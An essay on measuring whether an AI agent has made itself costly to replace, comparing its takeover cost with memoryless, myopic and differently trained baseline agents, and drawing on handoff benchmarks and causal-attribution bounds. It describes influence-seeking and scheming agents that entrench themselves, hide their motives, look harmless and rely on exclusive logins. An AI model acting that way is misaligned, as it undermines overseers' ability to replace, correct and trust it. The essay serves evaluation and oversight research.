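# Using memoryless, myopic and differently trained agents as baselines for the switching costs an AI agent creates

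## Why an agent that is hard to replace need not have sought to be

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file system, a spreadsheet or an email account. A firm that leaves one agent in charge of the same work for months may find that replacing it has become expensive. The agent's tendency to hold on to its position could cause that expense, but so could the work itself. One proposed way to tell these causes apart is to compare the agent with baseline agents. An evaluator gives the same work to agents that lack memory, or that had short-sighted or otherwise different training, and measures how hard each one is to replace.

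Suppose a firm has an agent reconcile its supplier invoices. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery note, pays those that agree and queries the rest. After twelve months it has produced a folder of scripts, a long file of notes to itself and a list of exceptions. One supplier bills freight separately. Another changed its bank details in March, but refunds on older invoices still go to the old account. One script rounds tax differently for orders from before a certain date, and nobody in the accounts office knows why. The books balance, but the firm now wants to move the work to a cheaper model or back to a clerk, and the clerk cannot follow what is in the folder.

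Three things could make an agent hard to replace. The work may require extensive notes, since suppliers have quirks that somebody has to write down, and any agent or human clerk would have a thick file after a year. The agent may write badly, patching scripts where it should tidy them, with no purpose behind it. Or training may have favoured policies that become hard to remove, where a policy is the rule that determines what an agent does next from what it observes. Only the training explanation involves influence-seeking, a disposition to gain or keep a role in decisions beyond what the task calls for.

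The firm's response would depend on why the agent is hard to replace. It would budget for documentation if the cause were quirky suppliers, and introduce code review if the cause were badly written code. If the agent had sought influence, the firm would have reason to distrust the same model everywhere else it works.

### Switching cost and path dependence

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, says that a switching cost arises whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to its current seller that it would have to repeat for a new one. A simple example is closing a bank account and opening another; learning a second software package takes more effort. The invoice firm's investment is a year of supplier knowledge, in a form that the present agent can use but a successor cannot. The switching cost is how much more it would cost to move the work than to stay with the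 present agent.

Klemperer gives examples of both unplanned and deliberate switching costs. A software package can take weeks to learn without anyone having intended that. Gillette repeatedly changed the design of its razors so that rivals could not sell compatible blades. The size of a switching cost does not show whether anyone created it on purpose.

Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, worked out the deliberate version for people. They mostly discuss corporate managers who spend the firm's money on assets that they run better than anyone else would. They add that the argument holds for anybody who values a job, and mention a secretary whose filing system makes sense to nobody else. Their model is short. Let $I$ be the investment in the manager's speciality, $p$ its cost per unit and $B(I)$ the profit it yields per unit of managerial ability, with diminishing returns.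 The manager has ability $a_m$ and the best replacement has a lower ability $a_r$. The firm does best at the level $I^*$ where one more unit just pays for itself:

$$a_m B'(I^*) = p$$

Once the firm has sunk the money, replacing the manager would lose it

$$(a_m - a_r)\,B(I)$$

and the manager can bargain for part of that gap as pay. At $I^*$ a little more investment costs shareholders almost nothing but widens the gap. A manager who owns only a small share of the firm therefore invests past $I^*$.

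The gap is already positive at $I^*$, though, because a firm would lose money by replacing even a manager who ignores his own position and invests exactly what shareholders would want. Entrenchment accounts only for the part of the gap that comes from investing beyond $I^*$, and the board cannot observe $I^*$. As Shleifer and Vishny note, a board may easily see that an investment has made the firm more dependent on its manager without knowing whether the investment was worth making. Similarly, the invoice firm can see that it depends on its agent, but it does not know how much dependence the work would have created anyway.

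Dependence can also build up without anyone planning it. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. His example is the typewriter keyboard, whose inventor rearranged the keys in the early 1870s to stop the typebars from jamming. By the 1890s better machines had removed the problem, but typists had learned the layout, and manufacturers found it cheaper to adapt machines to typists than the other way round. David considers a conspiracy among the manufacturers but sets it aside, writing that the larger system of machines, typists and typing schools "was nobody's design".

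He illustrates the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn again. If the leading colour's advantage grows without limit, one colour eventually takes over the urn, and nobody can know beforehand which one.

The invoice folder could fill up in much the same way. In the first week the agent happens to record exceptions as free text. In the second month it writes a script that reads the text, and by the sixth month four scripts depend on it. Using a plain table that a clerk could read would have taken no extra work in the first week, but each new script makes it harder to switch to one.

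Klemperer reports that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the details of the keyboard story, but the urn model does not depend on them. Path dependence does not by itself make an outcome bad, and David says in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. It also does not show that an agent never sought to be hard to replace, because the early events that matter so much may, as Klemperer says, be accidental or strategic. An agent that did seek to stay would get the most from its effort in the first few weeks.

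### Opaque work without a purpose

Agents produce tangled work even where it gains them nothing. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 coding agents build programs in stages, across 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent received a new specification and the folder it had left at the previous one, but none of the earlier conversation. The researchers tracked verbosity, the share of redundant or duplicated lines, and "structural erosion", the share of the code's total weight that lies in functions with more than ten independent paths. A function's weight is its number of independent paths times the square root of its length.

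Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one search tool, most of the decisions ended up in a single function, which had grown to 117 lines. Instructions to write clean code improved the first version, but later versions deteriorated at the same rate.

Orlanski and colleagues also examined 473 open-source Python repositories, which also degrade, but less often and by smaller margins than the agents' code. This suggests that some of the decay comes from the work itself and that agents add more, although the comparison is loose because the people and the agents were writing different programs.

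Nobody in the experiment was about to replace the agent, so the tangle did not protect it from replacement. This supports bad writing as an explanation for the invoice folder but does not prove it, because a habit that training had favoured for other reasons would also show up in a benchmark. Erosion and verbosity also do not measure how long a successor would need to find its way around.

### How training could favour influence-seeking

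Developers do not set out to reward an invoice agent for being irreplaceable. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019) explains how training might favour influence-seeking anyway. Training tries out many policies and keeps those that score well. Some policies that model the world well enough may seek influence, and they will score well too, because scoring well in training is a way to gain influence. Developers then cannot use the score to tell them apart from policies that simply aim to do the job.

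Christiano did not claim to know how often training would encounter influence-seeking policies. He was worried because influence is useful for a wide variety of goals, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He found some reassurance in the fact that training makes small changes to policies that already work, so it might arrive at a policy that does roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But a more sophisticated policy with an imperfect grasp of the goal could raise its score by understanding the goal better or by seeking influence a little more, and training would keep either change. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

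He also expected it to be hard to remove. If developers give more influence to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to get influence. In his account, influence-seeking systems at first advance mostly by being useful and looking harmless, so an invoice agent of this kind would reconcile invoices very well.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put similar reasoning into a causal graph in December 2025, which they call the behavioral selection model. The graph starts with a cognitive pattern, a part of the AI's computation that helps choose its actions. Arrows lead from the pattern to its actions, then to consequences such as a high reward, and then to the pattern's survival in the AI that customers use. The final node is "I have influence through deployment". Under the behavioral selection model, the patterns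 most likely to drive the finished AI's behaviour are those whose actions in training do most to bring about that influence.

"Influence" here means the effect of a cognitive pattern on what the deployed system does, and it doesn't imply power over an organisation. For example, a pattern that makes the agent open every supplier email with "Dear Sir or Madam" has influence through deployment thousands of times a day without having any power over the firm.

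Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay by Mallen, describes three families of motivation that this kind of selection favours:

- Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something close to it in the causal chain, such as reward.
- Schemers have some long-term goal of their own and seek selection as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives that together produce behaviour that training selects. The invoice agent might have a habit of patching whichever script failed last, another of writing confident summaries and another of never deleting a note.

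When best adapted to training, all of them behave almost identically in it, so something other than the score must determine which one emerges. Mallen suggests simplicity as one factor. A schemer has to keep reasoning that being selected serves its further goal. The model may lose that step during training because it never affects the score, which would leave a fitness-seeker.

The deployment influence-seeker, a variety of fitness-seeker, comes close to the worry about the invoice agent. It wants to be the one doing the work in deployment, even at the expense of reward. Redwood Research argues that developers could produce such an agent by accident. An agent that grabs at reward tends to reveal itself, and developers then train against the behavior they saw. An influence-seeker stays hidden, so it is harder to remove by training.

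This argument does not yet fully explain the folder. A training episode usually ends long before anyone tries to replace the agent, and in those cases no reward depended on how hard the agent was to replace. Selection could still explain the folder if a general drive to stay in use carried over into a situation that training never contained. Alternatively, customers' choices could feed back into development, with firms keeping the agents they cannot easily drop and developers building the next model on those agents. This feedback would favour a habit of tangled filing even if the habit had no purpose. Bad writing and selected behaviour would then differ only in why the habit exists, where "selected" means that training or deployment choices favoured the policies that had it.

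The evidence for any of this in current systems is indirect. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls its analysis speculative. The signs it lists in current models include writing the expected test answers into the code, training on the test set and playing down problems. These are ways of scoring well that don't make an agent harder to remove.

### Why the folder cannot settle it

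Suppose an auditor reads the invoice folder line by line and finds no comment explaining why one script rounds tax differently for old orders. A clerk in a hurry could have left the script like that, and so could a careless agent or one that benefited from being the only party to understand it. These explanations imply different things about what other agents would have left behind after the same year, but the folder shows only what this agent left.

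Evidence such as a script that revokes the clerk's password or a note that spells out a plan would tell her more. Finding no such evidence proves little, because an influence-seeker of the sort Mallen describes would avoid leaving any. Asking the agent why it wrote the script is unreliable for the same reason, since an influence-seeker would avoid revealing its motive.

Under the proposal, an evaluator produces the missing folders by restoring the firm's systems to their state on the first day and giving baseline agents the same twelve months of invoices. A memoryless agent carries no notes, history or other private state from one session to the next. A myopic agent has been trained only on the immediate results of its actions. Other baseline agents have been trained in entirely different ways. The same successor then takes over each finished folder, and the evaluator measures the effort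 it needs to continue the work. This effort, called the takeover cost, is a practical stand-in for switching cost. Any difficulty that the suppliers' quirks impose on every agent should appear in every folder, so the evaluator subtracts a baseline agent's takeover cost from the deployed agent's. Only the excess counts as possible evidence of influence-seeking that training selected, and it can have other causes.

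No published study appears to have run this design in full, but researchers have tested parts of it, mostly on software. *Handoff Debt* (2026) reports 2,172 main runs in which one coding agent took over an interrupted task from another. The runs held the half-finished work constant and varied only the handoff information. *SWE-Residual* (2026) reports that the success rates of five frontier agents were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when they inherited a predecessor's flawed work than when they started the same tasks clean. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models passed 81% of sessions that they took over from a weaker model that had already done something wrong, compared with 97% when they began the tasks themselves. Inherited work can therefore make a successor much less likely to succeed, and evaluators can measure the effect.

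*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) examines lock-in by looking at the agent that creates it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose its own provider's ecosystem in the first file of 75.6% of projects. In those projects, the ecosystem persisted in later files at a rate of 90.3%, although the later tasks were conceptually separate. A steady preference applied anew in each file could also produce high persistence, so the figure is weaker evidence of path dependence than it looks. None of the four studies varies the first agent's disposition and then measures how much effort the next agent needs.

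## Measuring what it costs another agent to take over

The most direct way to learn how hard the invoice folder is to take over is to have another agent do it. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. She stops the first agent at a point she fixed in advance, such as the end of the twelfth month.
2. She copies the whole workspace, including scripts, notes, ledger and mailbox, and freezes the copy so that every later run starts from the same state.
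3. She gives the copy to a successor along with the next piece of work, here the thirteenth month's invoices. The successor has the same model, tools, instructions and budget in every test, whichever agent filled the folder.
4. She records whether the successor gets the work right, how many actions it takes, how many tokens it uses (the word fragments by which providers charge for a model), how long it runs, and what it breaks that worked before.
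5. She repeats the takeover from the same copy, since two runs of one model rarely go the same way.

Having a new agent take over separates the state of the work from the habits of whoever produced it. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) does this by giving a new session the code from late in a run, which helps show whether two setups differ in the code they have reached or in how their agents check it.

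Any one of these measurements can mislead. For example, a successor that gives up after ten actions seems to need little effort. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares effort only on tasks that an agent solved from both starting points. This excludes runs in which the agent gave up, but also work that proved too hard, so effort figures need the success rate beside them. Running time depends partly on how busy the servers are, so *Handoff Debt* leaves it out of its comparisons.

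### Handing over the files with and without their history

The main runs in *Handoff Debt* used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that check each fix. A Qwen model started every task. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the source code and again after its first test result. In 31 tasks it also edited the code after a failed test, and they interrupted it there too. This produced 181 handoff points, and three successors continued from each: the same Qwen model, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Devstral.

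Each successor made four attempts at every point, with different information about the earlier work each time. In one attempt, it saw only the files. In the others, it also saw the full log of the first agent's run, a free-form summary, or a form with fixed fields such as the files changed, the latest test result and any remaining doubts.

With only the files, the median takeover took 99 events for Qwen, 49 for Gemma and 175 for Devstral, where an event is a model action or a tool result. Adding any of the three kinds of history cut the median by 20 to 59%. The full log cut it the most, by 57 to 59%, but made the opening prompt about twelve times as long. Success rates changed less, rising by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points with the log. For Qwen and Gemma, the two kinds of notes raised them by 1.1 to 5.0 points, which could be chance. The event counts leave out the work of writing the notes.

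The same frozen files can therefore be easy or hard to take over, depending on what comes with them. For the invoice agent, the evaluator would want to run the takeover with and without the agent's notes. If the successor copes only with the notes, the firm's knowledge of its suppliers is in the notes rather than the scripts, so the firm should keep the notes.

The main runs all had the same first agent, so a supplementary study in *Handoff Debt* comes closer to comparing what different agents leave behind. Qwen, Gemma and Devstral each started the same 75 tasks, which gave 510 handoff points. All three successors continued from every point under all four views, for a total of 6,120 runs. The table gives the median number of events when Devstral was the successor.

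| First agent | Handoff points | Files only | Full log | Summary | Fixed-field form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 181 | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| Gemma | 145 | 179 | 97 | 141 | 131 |
| Devstral | 184 | 173 | 95 | 133 | 137 |

The first agents' own runs differed in length, with a median of 167 events for Devstral and 49 for Gemma. Yet the successor needed almost the same number of events to take over from the files each had left. The number varied more with their logs, and the successor needed a third more events with Gemma's than with Qwen's.

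The first agent may matter more than these results suggest, because the interruptions came early, often after a single edit, when no agent had had much chance to shape the files. The handoff points also differed between agents. Only 14 of Gemma's came after a failed test and a further edit, compared with 40 of Devstral's, and in the main runs such handoffs required the most effort from successors.

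### Why takeover cost is not yet switching cost

A high takeover cost does not by itself give the firm a reason to keep its agent. If the thirteenth month's invoices are difficult, the present agent will spend a lot on them too. Let $T$ be the takeover cost and $K$ what the present agent would spend on the same work. Let $R$ be whatever else the move costs, such as setting up new logins. The switching cost is then

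$$S = T + R - K$$

Two folders can be equally hard for a successor to take over for different reasons. One is so disorganized that the agent that made it also gets lost in it. The other is easy for its maker, which has a private file explaining where everything is. Their takeover costs are equal, but only the second folder ties the firm to its agent. Careless work tends to raise both $T$ and $K$, whereas an agent that sought to stay would gain most from raising $T$ and keeping $K$ low. To measure the difference, an evaluator has to give the thirteenth month's work to the original agent as well as the successor.

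Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured both sides on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They paired a cheap model with a stronger, more expensive one from the same family and switched from one to the other partway through a task. The seven switch points ranged from the 5th percentile to the median of the first model's run lengths on tasks of similar difficulty. The comparison covers only tasks still unfinished at the switch. The successor received the files and the full log. The table shows the average cost per task and the share of tasks solved.

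| Switch | Staying | Switching | Difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | $0.40, 60.7% | $1.61, 69.2% | +$1.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | $0.06, 58.7% | $0.36, 67.5% | +$0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | $0.85, 75.8% | $0.51, 65.6% | −$0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | $0.47, 85.8% | $0.41, 81.0% | −$0.06 |

Both totals include the first model's work before the switch, so that work cancels out when they are subtracted. The difference is $T - K$, since switching models in this experiment involved no new logins or staff training.

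Switching from Opus to Haiku saved 34 cents a task, even though Haiku had to make sense of another model's work, so the switching cost in money was negative. But the share of tasks solved would also fall by about ten percentage points. A switching cost therefore means little unless the quality of the work stays the same or the evaluator puts a price on the loss. Part of each difference also comes from the price of the model, not from the state in which the first model left the work.

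A firm can also discard the first agent's work and start again. Restarting with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's abandoned attempt, and solved 79.2% of the tasks. Continuing from Haiku's work cost $1.61 and solved fewer. For the GPT pair, restarting would have cost more than continuing ($0.51 against $0.36) but solved 83.7% of the tasks instead of 67.5%. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures from existing runs rather than running the restarts.

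If a firm can start again, switching agents costs it at most what starting again would cost. A firm can easily discard a half-finished bug fix. But the invoice firm cannot discard the year of payments it has already made to its suppliers, and a new agent would have to relearn all the suppliers' quirks.

### Starting from agent code and from human code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeThread, a framework for varying who did the earlier work. The researchers take a benchmark task and empty the functions it concerns, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent then rewrites the functions from a description. The researchers keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests that the human original passed and does not already solve the benchmark task. The same model then attempts the task once on the human version and once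 on the agent version.

In 12 of the 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), the model solved fewer tasks when it built on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks often involve editing several files.

The exceptions were small. GPT-5 did better on agent code in two benchmarks, by 3.1 and 0.8 points. On FeatBench, a set of feature requests, MiniMax M2.5 solved the same share either way and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 6.2 points. FeatBench had only 16 tasks in this comparison, so Claude's gain was one task and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop was two.

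Each model made one attempt per task and version, so some of the differences are due to luck. In 454 cases, a model solved the task from one version but failed it from the other. The model succeeded from the human version in 64.3% of these cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected from luck alone.

Neither the complexity nor the length of the agent's first piece of code predicted which version won, which is a reason not to use the erosion and verbosity scores from *SlopCodeBench* as substitutes for a takeover test. The odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high when the agent had changed a function's behaviour by altering how it checks its inputs or handles errors. In the invoice folder, this might be a script that skips an unreadable invoice number where a person would have made it stop and report an error. The association leaves a lot unexplained, because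 a language model acting as judge connected the failing test to such a change in only 20.6% of the cases it examined.

CodeThread has only two steps, while *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent's work accumulate over chains of related bugs. It uses 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, and nearly all the chains are three bugs long. In the reset condition, the agent starts each bug from a repository that contains the reference fixes for the earlier ones. In the inherited condition, it starts from the repository as it left it, in a new session with no memory of the earlier bugs.

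Agents solved 58.9% of bugs with resets and 36.5% with inherited code, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing long conversations. The share fell in all 21 combinations of model and method. There was almost no gap on the first bug in a chain, because nothing had accumulated yet. By the third bug, agents working from summaries of their conversation solved 68.4% after a reset and 20.6% on inherited code, a relative drop of 70%. Success after a reset tended to rise along the chain, so the later bugs were not harder in themselves.

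A third condition in *ChainSWE* kept the agent's conversation going from one bug to the next. This resembles keeping the present agent, while the new session resembles replacing it with a copy that has only the files. The continuing agents solved 36.9% of the bugs, compared with 36.5% for the new sessions. GPT-5.5 gained 4.6 points from keeping its conversation, but the other models gained almost nothing. For most models, then, the private knowledge an agent had built up over three bugs was no reason to keep it, though three bugs give an agent little chance to learn anything that is not already in the code.

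Inherited code can lower success because it is hard to work with or because it is wrong. Pan and colleagues separated these causes on 100 sequences of three changes, using five coding systems and two models. Over 1,996 paired attempts, agents' success rate on the next task was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier code than from the developers' code. But in 68% of the pairs, the agent's code was already failing tests for earlier changes. When the agent's code passed all those tests and had not already solved the next task, agents did about as well from their own code as from the developers', ending with every test passing in 57.0% and 54.3% of attempts respectively. When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it used about 3% more tokens on its own code, a difference that could be due to chance.

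This does not fit easily with CodeThread, where models still tended to do worse on agent code even though it had also passed the existing tests. The discrepancy may be due to different models or to smaller tasks, since the typical developer change in the sequences was 17 lines long, but neither study settles the question.

The invoice evaluator should check whether the books are right before she hands them over. If the successor spends a week correcting wrong payments, the takeover cost will be high, but those errors are a reason to replace the first agent and don't show that it made itself hard to replace. She should record the effort spent repairing the work separately from the effort spent understanding it.

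### What a takeover test leaves out

All the successors so far were agents, but the invoice firm may want to go back to a clerk. Patel and colleagues did not test people building on agent code, because that would have required recruiting many developers, whose familiarity with the code would have been hard to control. An agent's effort predicts a clerk's poorly. A model can read in a moment a notes file that would take the clerk days, but the clerk may remember the supplier who bills freight separately from before the agent arrived.

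Much of what a successor needs may also be missing from the files. *Take It From Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of model and coding tool, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 37 requests in projects whose requirements were scattered through earlier conversations. The agents received the full conversation history and the project in its current state, and on average completed 4.95% of the requests. When they received the correct list of requirements instead, the share of attempts that preserved earlier requirements rose from 51.35% to 90.99%. The completion rate rose only to 8.11%, because the agents still mostly failed to make the new change.

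Knowing what people had agreed earlier thus helped the agents mainly to avoid breaking things. In these projects, somebody had written the agreements down. If a supplier agreed by telephone that its March invoices could wait and nobody recorded it, the successor can't learn this from a copy of the workspace.

The test also misses the work of getting access, because a frozen copy normally starts with whatever permissions the test needs. In the firm, the agent might hold the only login to a supplier's portal, or the bank might take weeks to approve a new user. An agent that sought to stay could rely on such obstacles without making the folder any harder to read. The switching cost can therefore be high even when the takeover cost is low, so the evaluator should also list every account, key and scheduled job that would have to be transferred.

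After a year, the accounts office may trust the agent enough to have stopped checking its payments, but it would check a new agent's for months. This extra checking belongs to $R$, and none of these experiments includes it. Successors also have to decide how far to trust what they inherit. The prompts in *Handoff Debt* instructed them to treat the earlier agent's notes as history and to verify important claims. *Handoff Debt* reports that some successors still relied too heavily on the earlier agent's interpretation and continued with an unproductive approach.

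### How the choice of successor changes the answer

Gemma and Devstral each took over from the same 181 handoff points with only the files to go on. Gemma's median takeover took 49 events, and Devstral's took 175. The number of events a takeover needs depends on both the folder and the successor, so a comparison between two folders is fair only if the same successor takes over both.

A ranking of the folders based on one successor might not hold for another. Ganz and colleagues found that deleting the first model's log while keeping its files could help or hurt, depending on which model took over. They measured the share of the stronger model's advantage in solving tasks that survived the switch. When the stronger model took over, deleting the weaker model's log raised this share from 47% to 64% for the Claude pair and from 36% to 84% for the GPT pair. When the weaker model took over, deleting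 the stronger model's log lowered it from 50% to 28% for the Claude pair and from 79% to 53% for the GPT pair. Long notes in the invoice folder could likewise hinder one successor and help another.

The successor also has to be neither too weak nor too strong for the work. If it fails nearly every request, as the agents tested by Wang and colleagues did, it will fail on tidy and tangled folders alike. A successor that handles every request easily will succeed on both, although it might spend more effort on the tangled one. It makes sense to test several successors, including the one the firm would switch to, and check whether the same folder is harder for all of them.

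A successor from the same model family as the first agent may choose the same file names, divide scripts up in the same way and interpret a terse note as the first agent meant it. The takeover would then look easy, even though a clerk or another company's model would struggle to make sense of the folder. The firm could easily replace its agent only with a model from the same family.

To test for this, an evaluator can take two families, $A$ and $B$, and have each take over the other's work as well as its own. If $T_{AB}$ is the takeover cost when $B$ continues $A$'s work, the average advantage of staying within a family is

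$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(T_{AB} + T_{BA}) - (T_{AA} + T_{BB})\right]$$

If $A$ writes messier folders than $B$, the mess adds about as much to $T_{AB}$ as to $T_{AA}$, so it cancels out. If a successor is slow with everything, that slowness also cancels out.

Existing experiments provide little evidence about $H$. CodeThread, *ChainSWE* and the study by Pan and colleagues have the same model build on its own earlier work, and Ganz and colleagues switched only between models in the same family. *Handoff Debt* tested all nine pairings of its three models, but it reports detailed figures for different first agents only where Devstral was the successor. Devstral showed no clear advantage on its own work. It took 173 events when continuing from its own files and 175 from Qwen's, and with the full log it took more events on its own work than on Qwen's. However, the tasks were short and the handoff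 points were unmatched, and similarity between models in the same family might matter more in a folder that one agent has filled for a year.

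## Calculating the excess over a baseline

Once the same successor has taken over the folders that several agents left, the evaluator can subtract. Let $K(a)$ be the mean takeover cost after agent $a$ has done the work, with the tasks and the successor held fixed. (The plain $K$ in the formula for switching cost meant something else, the present agent's own spending.) If $d$ is the deployed agent and $b$ a baseline agent, the excess is

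$$E(b) = K(d) - K(b)$$

The table works this out for the invoice firm, in successor actions. The figures are invented.

| Agent that did the year's work | $K(a)$ | Excess of the deployed agent | Share of the deployed agent's 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed agent | 80 | | |
| Same model without memory | 62 | 18 | 22.5% |
| Myopic version | 66 | 14 | 17.5% |
| Another model with memory | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |

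The excess changes with the baseline because each baseline agent differs from the agent being measured in a different way. The memoryless agent has no private notes, so the 18 actions include all the effects of a year of notes on the folder, good or bad. The myopic agent keeps notes but was not rewarded in training for later effects, so the 14 actions include the results of any planning ahead, even planning that served the firm. The other model has both memory and ordinary training, but it has its own style of working and may also seek influence.

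The evaluator also cannot add the excesses together. If a tangled index of suppliers arises only in an agent that both keeps notes and plans ahead, removing either feature removes the index, so its switching cost is counted in both the excess over the memoryless baseline and the excess over the myopic one. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) describes the same overlap in epidemiology. Some people get lung cancer only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos. Their cases count towards both the share due to smoking and the share due to asbestos, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%.

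We can't attribute all 62 actions after the memoryless agent to the work itself either, because that agent may also write badly. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar interpretation in breast cancer research, where people took a figure of about 25% for the major risk factors to mean that the other 75% was unexplained.

An excess share also depends on the firm. Greenland and Robins give the example of the gene for phenylketonuria, which leads to severe mental disability only in people who eat enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population where everyone eats little of it, the share of cases due to the gene approaches zero. Similarly, an agent that hides what it learns about suppliers would add little to the takeover cost in a firm whose suppliers have no quirks.

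### What the subtraction contains

Let $K_0(a)$ be the takeover cost that agent $a$ would have left if it had been the same in every other way but had not sought influence. Nobody can observe this quantity, but it gives a definition of the effect of influence-seeking:

$$I(a) = K(a) - K_0(a)$$

Substituting $K_0(a) + I(a)$ for each takeover cost gives

$$K(d) - K(b) = I(d) - I(b) + D, \qquad D = K_0(d) - K_0(b)$$

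The measured excess is therefore the effect of influence-seeking in the deployed agent, minus the same effect in the baseline agent, plus $D$, every other difference between them. The identity holds by definition, but the evaluator measures only the left-hand side. Very different situations could produce the excess of 10 actions over the other model:

| $I(d)$ | $I(b)$ | $D$ | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
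| 10 | 0 | 0 | Only the deployed agent sought influence |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Neither did, but the deployed agent writes worse scripts |
| 25 | 15 | 0 | Both did, the deployed agent more |
| 30 | 0 | −20 | The deployed agent did, but it also writes better scripts |

When both agents seek influence, the baseline is contaminated and the excess understates the effect of influence-seeking. If both seek it equally, the excess doesn't show the effect at all. This is a particular risk when the two agents have similar training. The memoryless agent in the example is the same trained model as the deployed one, so it may have the same disposition to seek influence and lack only the notes it would need to act on it.

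The excess can also be negative. The baseline agent may seek influence more than the deployed agent does, or the deployed agent may be tidier. Influence-seeking could even lower the takeover cost, making $I(d)$ itself negative. For example, an agent that gains influence by looking harmless, as Christiano expected, might keep a folder that any clerk can read. An excess of zero or less therefore does not show that the deployed agent isn't seeking influence.

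Rearranging the identity shows when a positive excess is informative:

$$I(d) = E(b) + I(b) - D$$

If influence-seeking does not make the baseline agent's folder easier to take over ($I(b) \ge 0$), and the deployed agent's other features do not make its folder harder to take over ($D \le 0$), then $I(d)$ is at least as large as the excess. The evaluator would need separate tests to justify assuming that $D \le 0$.

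The published figures closest to $K(a)$ are in *Handoff Debt*, and they show how easily $D$ can arise. When Devstral is the successor, Gemma's files have an excess of six events over Devstral's own, but the handoff points were not matched, which could account for all six.

### From extra actions to affected workflows

An excess of 22.5% is a share of the successor's actions. It is not the share of workflows in which influence-seeking played a part, or the probability that it played a part in this one. To get a figure for workflows, the evaluator has to count them, for example by calling a workflow locked in when its takeover cost passes a limit she set beforehand.

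Imagine that 40 of 100 workflows become locked in under the deployed agent and 30 under the baseline agent. These figures are also invented. The excess is 10, but the two totals do not reveal how many workflows are the same ones. Let $n$ be the number locked in under both:

| | Locked in under baseline | Not locked in under baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked in under deployed agent | $n$ | $40 - n$ | 40 |
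| Not locked in under deployed agent | $30 - n$ | $30 + n$ | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Since no cell can be negative, $n$ lies between 0 and 30, so the number locked in only under the deployed agent, $40 - n$, lies between 10 and 40. It is 10 if the deployed agent locks in all 30 workflows that the baseline agent locks in, and 40 if the two agents lock in entirely different workflows.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the general version. Their probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did occur. Here the cause is using the deployed agent instead of the baseline agent. If $p_d$ and $p_b$ are the shares of workflows locked in under each, and the agents work on comparable workflows, the bounds are

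$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_d - p_b)}{p_d} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_d,\; 1 - p_b)}{p_d}$$

With $p_d = 0.4$ and $p_b = 0.3$, the probability of necessity lies between 25% and 100%. Multiplying by the 40 locked-in workflows again gives 10 to 40 workflows. Tian and Pearl prove that narrowing these bounds requires further assumptions or data. The lower bound exceeds 50% only when the deployed agent locks in more than twice as many workflows as the baseline agent.

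Assuming monotonicity would settle the number. Monotonicity here means that the deployed agent never leaves open a workflow that the baseline agent would have locked in. The bottom-left cell is then zero, $n$ is 30, and exactly 10 workflows are locked in only under the deployed agent. But the assumption is doubtful here, because a deployed agent that keeps some folders tidy, whether to look trustworthy or because it is good at its job, could leave open a workflow that a careless baseline agent would have locked in.

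Records of ordinary use can also narrow the range. Tian and Pearl invent a drug trial in which 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it. They also invent records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, in which 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. From the trial alone, the probability that the drug was necessary for a user's death could be as low as one in eight. But the trial implies that 28 of the 2,000 patients in the records would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of these deaths, so both users who died would have survived without the drug.

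Firms likewise choose which work to give an agent, so records of real use might add information to the experiment. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens such bounds differently, by using whatever the analyst knows about which variables affect which.

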